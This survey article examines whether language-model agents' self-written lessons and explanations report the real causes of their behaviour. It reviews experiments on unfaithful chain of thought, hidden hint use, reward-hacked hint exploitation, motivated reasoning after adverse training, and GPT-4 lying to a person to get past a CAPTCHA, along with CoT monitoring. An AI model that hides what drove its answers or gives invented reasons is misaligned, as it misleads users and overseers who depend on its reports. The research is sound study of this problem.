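# Post-hoc rationalization in language models' self-written lessons and explanations

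## What an agent's lesson claims, and when the claim is true

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. When a user asks why it gave some answer, it will produce a reason that usually sounds sensible. An agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example through a web browser or a command line. After a task, many agents have the model write a *lesson*, which is an account of what it did, with advice, stored for later runs to read. Lessons can be useful, but the way a model produces them doesn't guarantee that they are true. The model may give a plausible reason for a choice that had a different cause, which is called *post-hoc rationalization*. The dispute about lessons is whether they record the causes of an agent's behavior or give plausible reasons for tendencies the model acquired in training.

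### How an agent runs and how it writes a lesson

Apart from chance, two things determine what a model does. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training fixed and that govern how it responds to any input. Its *context* is the text it reads before it responds: instructions, the user's request, logs of earlier steps, stored lessons. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write a single step of an agent as a random draw. In slightly altered notation:

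a ~ P(a | I, o, m; θ)

Here a is the action, I the standing instructions, o the latest observation (such as a web page or an error message), m what the agent has retrieved from memory, and θ the weights. The agent carries out the action, the environment returns a new observation, and this repeats until the task ends. Because each action is sampled, the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

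To write a lesson, the model reads the log of a finished run and turns it into a shorter text, which the agent adds to its memory. On a later task, m may include that text. This process leaves the weights θ unchanged, however many lessons the agent writes.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of this design. Its agent has three parts: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that reads the log and the score and writes down what went wrong. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections and then tries the task again. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores that the agent carries out by typing commands, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. Builders still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a Reflexion agent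 whose memory holds at most three entries.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for web browsing and programming tasks that learns from successes as well as failures. After each task, the model judges from the log, without an answer key, whether the run succeeded. The same model then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Its instructions are to analyze why a successful run succeeded and summarize strategies that would transfer, or to reflect on the causes of a failure and state lessons or preventive strategies. In a blog post about the system, also titled *ReasoningBank*, Yan and Lee (2026) give a sample lesson, which is to check the current page identifier before trying to load more results, to avoid getting caught in an infinite scroll.

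Both instructions require a cause, so the model supplies one even when a run succeeded by luck. When a new task arrives, the agent looks up the most similar past task and pastes the titles and contents of its lessons into the standing instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on the WebArena browsing benchmark from 40.5% to 48.8%. The gain is good evidence that the advice helps, but much weaker evidence that the diagnoses behind it are correct.

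### Three claims in one lesson

Take an invented lesson from an agent that maintains a website:

> I released the update without running the tests, because the deadline was close. Next time, run the full test suite before releasing.

The lesson makes one claim about what happened (a release with no tests), one about why (the deadline), and one about what to do next time. The log is enough to check the first claim. The advice is good if runs that follow it go better than runs that don't. It takes longer to explain what would make the causal claim true, but one of the three claims can be right while another is wrong.

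Suppose an agent writes that it skipped the tests because a deadline was close, and that running them would have caught a broken page. If it skips tests just as often with weeks to spare, and the test suite doesn't cover that page, then the lesson is right that the agent skipped the tests but wrong about why it skipped them and about whether running them would have helped.

Or suppose the agent did run the suite, saw a failure, and released anyway, which it never does when there is time. Now the lesson misreports the event, and its advice is idle, since the agent had already done what it recommends. Yet the deadline really did produce the hasty release. (One might object that a "because" cannot be true of an event that never took place. It is enough here that the lesson picks out the right factor for the release that did.)

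Finally, suppose the agent ran only the quick half of the test suite, as it does under any schedule, and the slow half would have caught the fault. The lesson's advice is then excellent, but its other claims are false.

Shinn and colleagues print a real lesson of roughly this last kind. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, picks up the mug, goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to switch the lamp on. Nothing happens, and the trial fails. According to the lesson, the agent's mistake was looking for the mug before the lamp. The lesson also gives the lamp's location and a plan to go there. On the next trial, the agent goes to desk 1, repeats its old plan word for word (mug, then lamp), picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

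Shinn and colleagues accept the diagnosis about order. The log better fits a more mundane explanation, that the agent was at the wrong desk and the location in the advice helped. Two trials can't settle which is right. Testing this would require rerunning the task with only the advice about order, and again with only the location.

### Cause as a difference between two rates

A log can show that a deadline was close when the agent released the update. It can't show that the release depended on the deadline. To find that out someone has to intervene, by running the agent again with the deadline changed and everything else as it was. This is a *counterfactual test*. Because actions are random draws, one rerun says little, and the thing to compare is rates. Write B for the behavior and c for the factor that the lesson names:

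effect of c on B = P(B | c present, all else fixed) − P(B | c absent, all else fixed)

The further this difference is from zero, the more the factor matters. If the agent skips its tests in 70 of 100 runs with a close deadline and in 10 of 100 with a distant one, the effect is 0.6 and the lesson correctly identifies a cause. If the counts are 70 and 68, the deadline had almost no effect.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a cause in this way in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They gave three models 50 requests for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an expected item, here Einstein, that appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a line into the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, saying it must leave that item out. With a crude version of the line, the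 item appeared in about 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 8% of those from two Qwen models. The effect of the line was therefore between −0.73 and −0.92, and the researchers could establish this without asking the models for any explanation.

Testing one factor with all else fixed has two complications. First, the size of an effect depends on the background. For example, a deadline may matter only where the instructions don't already insist on tests. Second, one factor can make another redundant. If the user also wrote "be quick", and either pressure is enough by itself, removing the deadline changes nothing, so the deadline wrongly appears to have no influence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find a related assumption behind tests that erase the words an explanation marks as important. The assumption, which they are careful not to endorse, is that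 each part of the input contributes independently. The remedy is to vary suspected factors together as well as one at a time, which requires more runs.

### Trigger and disposition

If the effect of 0.6 is right, "I skipped the check because of the deadline" is true, but it leaves a lot out. Another agent could run its tests under the same deadline, and the lesson doesn't explain why the deadline was enough to make this agent skip them.

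The deadline is the *trigger*, the feature of the situation that sets off the behavior. The tendency to drop checks under time pressure is a *disposition* encoded in the model's weights. Similarly, a window breaks both because a stone hit it and because glass is brittle, so an explanation that mentions only the stone isn't false.

In the notation above, a test for the trigger changes c in P(B | c; θ) and keeps θ fixed. A test for the disposition keeps the deadline and swaps the weights, for example for those of an earlier *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved partway through training. If the earlier checkpoint skips the tests in only 10 of 100 runs under the same deadline, then the training between the two checkpoints made the deadline sufficient to produce the skipping. A deadline can account for the whole difference between two runs of one model while training accounts for the whole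 difference between two models, because these are separate comparisons.

This matters because a disposition may have many triggers. An agent that drops checks under any pressure will also drop them when the queue is long or a customer is impatient, and a lesson about deadlines won't prevent that. Lessons are likely to mention triggers because the model writes them from a log, which contains context and actions but not the model's weights.

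### Faithful, plausible, and four ways to go wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A lesson is faithful if it names what caused the behavior.

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to bad answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. So human judgments of how good an explanation looks cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation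 simpler than the process it describes loses something, and none would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model. The proxies can still show the two properties moving in opposite directions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change. A prompt built around rationales produced edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but less likely to change the model's decision.

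A contrite tone is no better as a guide. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which answer came from a teenager, learned the truth, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, with some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, and it was also the model most subject to the bias it described. The study concludes that self-explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its answer. This result doesn't support that conclusion, because a model that stereotypes and then says so may have named the cause correctly. It does show that a model can diagnose its own errors fluently and still have poor judgment.

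When an explanation does go wrong, four terms describe how, and they are easy to run together.

*Post-hoc rationalization* is a plausible reason given for a choice that something else determined. When Hao and colleagues asked their models why Einstein was missing, common answers cited a focus on diversity of fields, although the inserted line had caused the omission.

*Confabulation* is giving a false account without representing it as false. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give fluent but mistaken explanations of their own behavior and sincerely believe them. A model would do something similar if it explained why it chose a web link by giving the reason people most often give for such choices, when that reason was false and nothing inside the model marked it as false.

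*Motivated reasoning* works toward a conclusion that the reasoner already favors. In an example from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent knows that two colleagues privately refuse to work with a third, who can do only one of the tasks. The agent considers telling the group that one of the two is well suited to a different task. In its reasoning, it first admits that this would contradict that colleague's self-assessment, but it concludes that the framing is truthful or defensible.

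*Lying* requires more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use the term "strategic deception" and require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the false statement for that reason. One of their examples is GPT-4 claiming a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

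These four terms overlap. "Post-hoc rationalization" describes how a stated reason relates to a choice, whereas confabulation and lying differ in what the model represents while it gives the reason, so the same rationalization could be either. Motivated reasoning can happen before the act and help cause it. The wording of a false explanation doesn't show which kind it is, so Shi and colleagues would look for further evidence, such as whether the statement changes when the incentive to mislead does. They class ordinary unfaithful reasoning as a side effect of training that rewarded plausible-sounding explanations. On that view, a false lesson by itself is not evidence of intent to deceive.

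### Why a stored lesson matters more than a single answer

A false explanation in a chat misleads whoever reads it, but when an agent writes a false lesson, as agents do, the lesson becomes part of the context in which the agent acts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that storage turns passing errors into long-lived ones, which inspecting the current request cannot repair. An old summary can override fresh evidence just because memory search ranks it higher. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the loop responsible, in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory and what it has written shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can contaminate many later steps.

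ReasoningBank adds new lessons to its store without pruning old ones. It keeps the original log with each lesson, but Ouyang and colleagues pass only the lesson's title and content to later runs. They instruct the model to discuss whether each lesson is relevant before acting, but without the log it cannot check whether the lesson is true. In Reflexion, the self-reflection model reads the stored reflections when it writes a new one, so a mistaken diagnosis of one failure is in its context when it diagnoses the next.

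## Experiments in which models leave out what moved their answers

Experimenters can tell that an explanation leaves out a cause only if they know the cause independently of the explanation, and the easiest way to ensure this is to plant the cause themselves. A counterfactual test then identifies the cases where the planted feature changed the answer. If the explanations in those cases never mention the feature, they have left out something that affected the answer.

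### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. Some prompts began with solved multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). In others, a user suggested which answer was correct. The models shifted toward (A) or the suggested answer, and their chains of thought defended the new answer on its merits without mentioning the pattern or the user's suggestion.

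nostalgebraist (2024), in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, takes the experiment as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The feature changes the answer but never turns up in the reasoning, so it seems to reach the answer by some other path. That makes the chain of thought look like a bystander, and it may not be one.

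*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by a team that includes all four of the original researchers, gives an example involving a question about oil spills. When the prompt is neutral, GPT-3.5 reasons that spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, and picks option A. When the prompt leans toward B, it argues that oil can break down and increase nutrients on balance. The second answer may well follow from the second argument, but the model leaves out why it argued that way, which makes this a case of motivated reasoning as well as omission.

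Chua and colleagues tested nine such biases and measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed toward it. A user's suggestion added 23 percentage points. A black square, placed next to the right answers in the examples and next to a wrong answer in the real question, added 52. The researchers then read 1,040 answers that had gone the biased way, from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. They found no mention of most of the biases. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of cases. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, 27% of all GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer, so checking the logic wouldn't have exposed the bias in those responses.

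GPT-3.5 wrote short chains of thought, and only when asked. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long ones before they answer, but these models also often leave out what moved their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had moved the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit the hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

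*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the closest comparison from 2026, tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download). Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the wrong option that the hint named. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

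It would be wrong to conclude that models became much more candid within a year. DeepSeek-R1 took part in both experiments and went from 39% to 74.8%. Young puts this down to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. That standard matters a great deal, as the rates for the five hints that add text to the prompt show:

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
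|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

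The gap between the two methods is most instructive for the professor hint. The keyword method passes any chain of thought that mentions the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. A model can mention the professor, say it will solve the problem itself, and still give the professor's answer. The keyword method would pass that chain of thought even though the model denied the hint's influence.

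Of the five hints, the consistency hint is the closest to a stored lesson, because it gives the model information about its own past behavior. By Claude Sonnet 4's assessment, it is also the influence that models acknowledge least.

### What the answer leaves out of the reasoning

These rates describe the chain of thought, which users often don't see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with each hint. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Across 819 cases, the words appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers.

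Length probably explains some of this gap. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source," "evaluation" and "consistent," which can easily appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long, while an answer of little more than a letter has no room to mention anything. Young hypothesizes that training produces the gap, because rewards that depend only on the final answer don't encourage a model to mention the hint in its answer. Whatever the explanation, a reader who sees only the answers misses much of what the reasoning contains.

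Hint experiments are limited as evidence about agents in two ways. First, they need a model that hints still influence. A LessWrong post, *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The post's view, as its title indicates, is that the tests are still mostly useful, and hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers in Young's 12 models. Second, disclosure may depend on how the hint looks. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model therefore has no single disclosure rate, and none of these percentages can be applied to the lessons it writes.

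### Comparing an explanation with the computation

A planted hint reveals only one cause of a model's answer, but researchers can sometimes examine the process that produced it more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using more interpretable parts called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They mapped which features influence which others on a given prompt, then suppressed groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

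In one arithmetic example, researchers had a model add 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel inside the model. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combined, they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one the model used.

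Here the model gave the usual explanation for a sum, with no planted or embarrassing influence to hide. The usual explanation is sometimes true. When the same researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model used an internal representation of Texas to reach Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have been largely correct. A reader who saw only the two explanations, and not the computations, couldn't tell which to trust.

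How often the mismatch occurs is unknown. The addition example shows that a model's fluent account of its method can be false, but it can't be used to estimate a rate. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are success cases.

### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

An explanation can also misstate when the model reached its conclusion. A chain of thought reads as though the model reached its conclusion by working through the steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the model had already reached its conclusion before writing them.

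They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, before the model had written a word of reasoning, the researchers recorded its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. From 500 training questions for each task they computed a direction:

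w = (average state before a "yes") − (average state before a "no")

On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon lined up with w and used that to predict the eventual answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social acceptability. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic.

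Logic was also the task where writing out the reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On anachronisms, the same model gained less than half a percentage point. This is what one would expect if the model picks its answers to easy questions before writing any reasoning and uses the written reasoning to work out hard ones.

Prediction alone doesn't show that the early state does anything. So the researchers added a multiple of w to the model's state as it wrote:

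steered state = state + α · w

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no." These pushes often reversed correct answers, and did so more effectively than equally large pushes in random directions.

In some of the reversed answers, the model invented a false premise that supported its conclusion. Pushed toward "yes" on a sports question, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence it was judging plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, though they didn't check whether the model represented the premise as false. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion ignored them. A model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. When another model classified 200 of the reversed answers, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises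 with a conclusion that ignored them, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them. This last combination may just be what a model writes when someone interferes with its internals.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers didn't depend on the text. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms changed. An early answer of this kind is therefore better described as a strong leaning than as a final decision.

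There are two reasons for caution. First, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have worked partly by biasing that last word directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. Second, when Cox and colleagues repeated the work on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, they could predict its answers well only for anachronisms, and pushing it had almost no effect on any task. They suspect that reasoning models make more of their decisions while writing out their reasoning. It is therefore unclear how often an agent built on a reasoning model chooses before it reasons.

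### Reasons written after the choice

When a model writes a lesson, it has clearly acted before it starts to explain. Chua and colleagues included a simple version of this situation among their nine biases. They inserted a wrong answer into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and asked the model to explain its reasoning. This made GPT-3.5 endorse the wrong answer 33 percentage points more often than it otherwise would have, even though the prompt made clear that the answer might be wrong.

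*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) isolates such cases with a guessing game, played by Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model sees ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." The experimenter's program writes the "DONE," so every run reaches the next question with the same text and the same internal state. Up to that point, a run in which the model will claim to have picked option 3 is identical to one in which it will claim option 7. When asked which option they had chosen, the models still answered, and their answers were spread over all ten.

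The models kept to a choice when it appeared in their context, so a failure of memory does not explain this. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models later assigned about 99.9% probability to 8. When Shkolnikov picked an option at random and left the result in the conversation, the models kept to it in about 99% of continuations.

When a choice was sampled at random, the models explained whichever choice came up. In another version, the instructions supplied both the choice and a reason for it (number 8, because it is even), and the models repeated that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that an explanation given after a choice can rationalize the choice without showing that the stated reason caused it.

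The second result is less reassuring than it sounds. The models repeated the reason stated in the text, but no choice had ever been made because 8 is even. An agent writing a lesson would presumably also repeat any reason it found in its log, whether or not that reason had produced the action.

In another experiment in the same work, Shkolnikov showed the models a log of equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Before each answer was sampled, the program checked which answer the model rated as more probable. Even when that was the correct answer, random sampling sometimes produced the wrong one. This was possible in only a minority of the situations tested (123 of 480 for Gemma, 31 of 480 for Qwen), because the sampling rule usually discards unlikely answers, but where it was possible, about one in five sampled answers was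 wrong. In these cases, correct and mistaken runs differ only in the random draw, so a model asked to explain the mistake could truthfully cite only chance.

### Explaining a choice the model didn't make

If explanations follow whatever choice the text shows, a model might also defend a choice it didn't make. Psychologists found that people do this and named it *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants justified the face they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with pairs of AI-written replies, and the 50 participants missed 91% of the swaps.

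Wu then tested 15 models. Each chose the better of two replies and gave its reasons. The experimenter responded along the lines of "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of 100 false attributions, but Wu prints an exchange in which it called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised A as focused and clear after being told it had preferred A.

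The models' own earlier reasons were still in the conversation, so a model could catch a false attribution by rereading them. To test how much this mattered, Wu had the models give only a letter in the first round. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of false attributions, up from 1.5%, and defended the reply it hadn't chosen even though its original letter was still in the conversation.

Wu's abstract overstates this jump by presenting it as the general finding. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, and six caught nearly every false attribution whether or not they had their reasons to consult. The models that did well were probably comparing the claim with the record, which is useful for writing lessons. But this only checks what happened, and a model can report an event correctly while inventing the motive. Mild pressure also undid this ability. When the experimenter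 attributed the choice correctly but pushed the model to change its mind, the median model did so 91% of the time.

A reason given afterward may still have something to do with the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this by having models choose among several candidates based on short profiles, then name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, such as the director's date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. If the stated reason had affected the choice, the model should now be more likely to pick that candidate.

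In one group of three models, adding the missing fact moved the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose from six candidates instead of four. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned, an effect that didn't depend on the model's stated reasons. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. Stated reasons may carry some information about a model's behavior, but this evidence suggests they carry little.

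### When a model needs its reasoning

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, responded to the hint experiments in its *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (METR, 2025). A model can use a hint that states the answer without reasoning about it. It can read "the answer is C," write a page of biology and put down C. But if the clue were a calculation whose result gives the letter, and the model could not do the calculation without writing it out, it could hardly use the clue without leaving traces in its written reasoning. METR found that when models needed their chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that they were using it.

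This fits the results of Cox and colleagues, whose predictions were weakest on the logic problems, where the models gained most from writing things out. The low disclosure rates therefore show that a chain of thought can omit an influence that is easy to absorb, but not that a model could carry out a complicated plan while writing about something else. A monitor that needs to detect the use of a clue can succeed even if the model never admits that the clue decided its answer.

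METR's argument holds because the reasoning helps produce the answer. A lesson plays no part in the run it describes, because the agent would have taken the same actions without writing it. In this respect, a lesson is much more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, or the reasons Shkolnikov's models gave for a number drawn at random, than like the reasoning a model writes while solving a hard problem.

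The transcript may contain that working, and then the lesson can draw on it. How useful the transcript is depends on what the agent was doing. An agent that had to figure out how to disable a failing test would probably have planned it in writing, and a log that keeps the reasoning would preserve the plan. Skipping the tests because a deadline is close requires no planning, since the agent only has to leave out a command. Its log may hold nothing about why except the deadline in the instructions, which is a ready-made reason.

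## The view that lessons rationalize what training instilled

On one view, most of the reasons agents give in their lessons are plausible explanations picked afterward for behavior that training instilled. For example, an agent might skip tests because training gave it a tendency to do so, then write a lesson that attributes the choice to a deadline mentioned in the log.

### The argument from shared weights

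Suppose training rewarded an agent for finishing tasks fast and never penalized it for skipping tests. The agent now skips them in 70 of 100 runs with a close deadline and in 68 of 100 without one. After a run with a close deadline, it writes a lesson. In the notation used earlier for actions, the lesson is one more random draw:

ℓ ~ P(ℓ | log, J; θ)

Here ℓ is the lesson and J the instructions for writing it. The weights θ also produced the act, since systems such as ReasoningBank use one model both to act and to write lessons. Training that made the agent likely to skip tests may therefore also have made it likely to write excuses for skipping them, so the lesson is not independent evidence about the act.

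The log doesn't show the agent's weights or the training behind them. Two agents could produce identical logs even if one skips tests only under pressure and the other always skips them. Nobody could tell these agents apart from their logs, so an agent that correctly describes its disposition in a lesson must draw on something besides the log.

The model has to give some cause, and people do skip tests because of deadlines, so it is likely to write "because the deadline was close" whether or not that is true, and in this case it is close to false.

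This argument can support the modest conclusion that lessons leave dispositions out because the writer lacks information about them, or the stronger one that the disposition slants the lesson in favor of the behavior. A second model with different training could write the lessons without the slant, but it would still lack the missing information because it would be reading the same log.

The modest conclusion assumes that a model can learn about itself only from its context. This is doubtful, because some models report preferences that training gave them. The strong conclusion needs evidence that training changes the reasons a model gives as well as what it does. The experiments showing this are fairly convincing.

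### Trained one way and instructed another

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model toward one behavior, gave it written principles that required the opposite, and examined how it reasoned. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a chain of thought and an answer. A scorer graded them, and the training made responses like the best one more likely and responses like the worst one less likely. They repeated this for ten rounds. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended on the answer, not the quality of the reasoning.

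Howe and Carroll used five settings. One used 300 harmful requests and rewarded the model for complying. The other four came from two sets of choices, one between a gamble and a safe option with a middling outcome, the other between a payoff now and a larger payoff later. They trained a separate model toward each of the four options.

They then tested each model on new questions, adding a "constitution" to its instructions. The constitution for harmful requests told the model to consider the user's intent, the potential risks and how it would reduce them. The model trained toward safe options got principles that favored risk, and the model trained toward gambles got the reverse. The two models trained on payoffs also got principles that opposed their training.

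The more training the models had, the less they followed the principles, though they tended to reinterpret them rather than set them aside. One model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would raise awareness by making people angry. Another was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down one about creating value, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year."

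Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grade the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning increased over training in all five settings. To check the judge, one author also graded 50 responses. The two grades matched in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. With the grades reduced to two groups (1–2 and 3–5), Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. This is good agreement, but it comes from a single rater who knew the hypothesis and from one round of one setting. The judge can also miss motivated reasoning, as when it gave the reasoning about the immediate payoff a 1.

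Within a setting, the principles and the test questions stayed the same from one round to the next. Only the weights changed, so it was training that produced the increase. The two models trained on gambles make this vivid. One defended caution against principles that asked for risk, and the other defended risk against principles that asked for caution. Choices like these offer respectable arguments on both sides, and training determined which ones the model used. (On its own, the pair would be weaker evidence, because the two models also read different principles.)

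These arguments also persuaded the original Llama model when Howe and Carroll asked it to judge whether answers complied with the principles. In a growing number of cases, it flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its verdict this way in at most 2 of 60 cases. The Llama result is a bad sign for stored lessons, because the model that reads a lesson is usually the one that wrote it and so is no harder to convince.

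Still, a lesson is written after the act, unlike a chain of thought, which comes before the answer. Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can accurately record a biased process. Their main prompt asked the model what it believed the correct response was before taking it through the principles, which practically invites it to defend that response. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly, and the model complied more. They used one small model and ran each experiment once. All of the training rewarded behavior that the later principles forbade, which developers are unlikely to do on purpose.

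### When training supplies the rules as well

Developers often train principles into a model instead of relying on its instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studied what happens when later training rewards the model for breaking those principles.

They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and taught it five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had no particular leaning toward America or those cheeses, so these two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They trained the model first on documents describing a model that follows the rules, then on sample answers, and then with reinforcement learning, using a judge that checked answers against the rules.

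The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that worked against the rules. In one version, models earned reward for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. The character-trained models, which had learned the rules, picked up this behavior more slowly. After 60 steps, they gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

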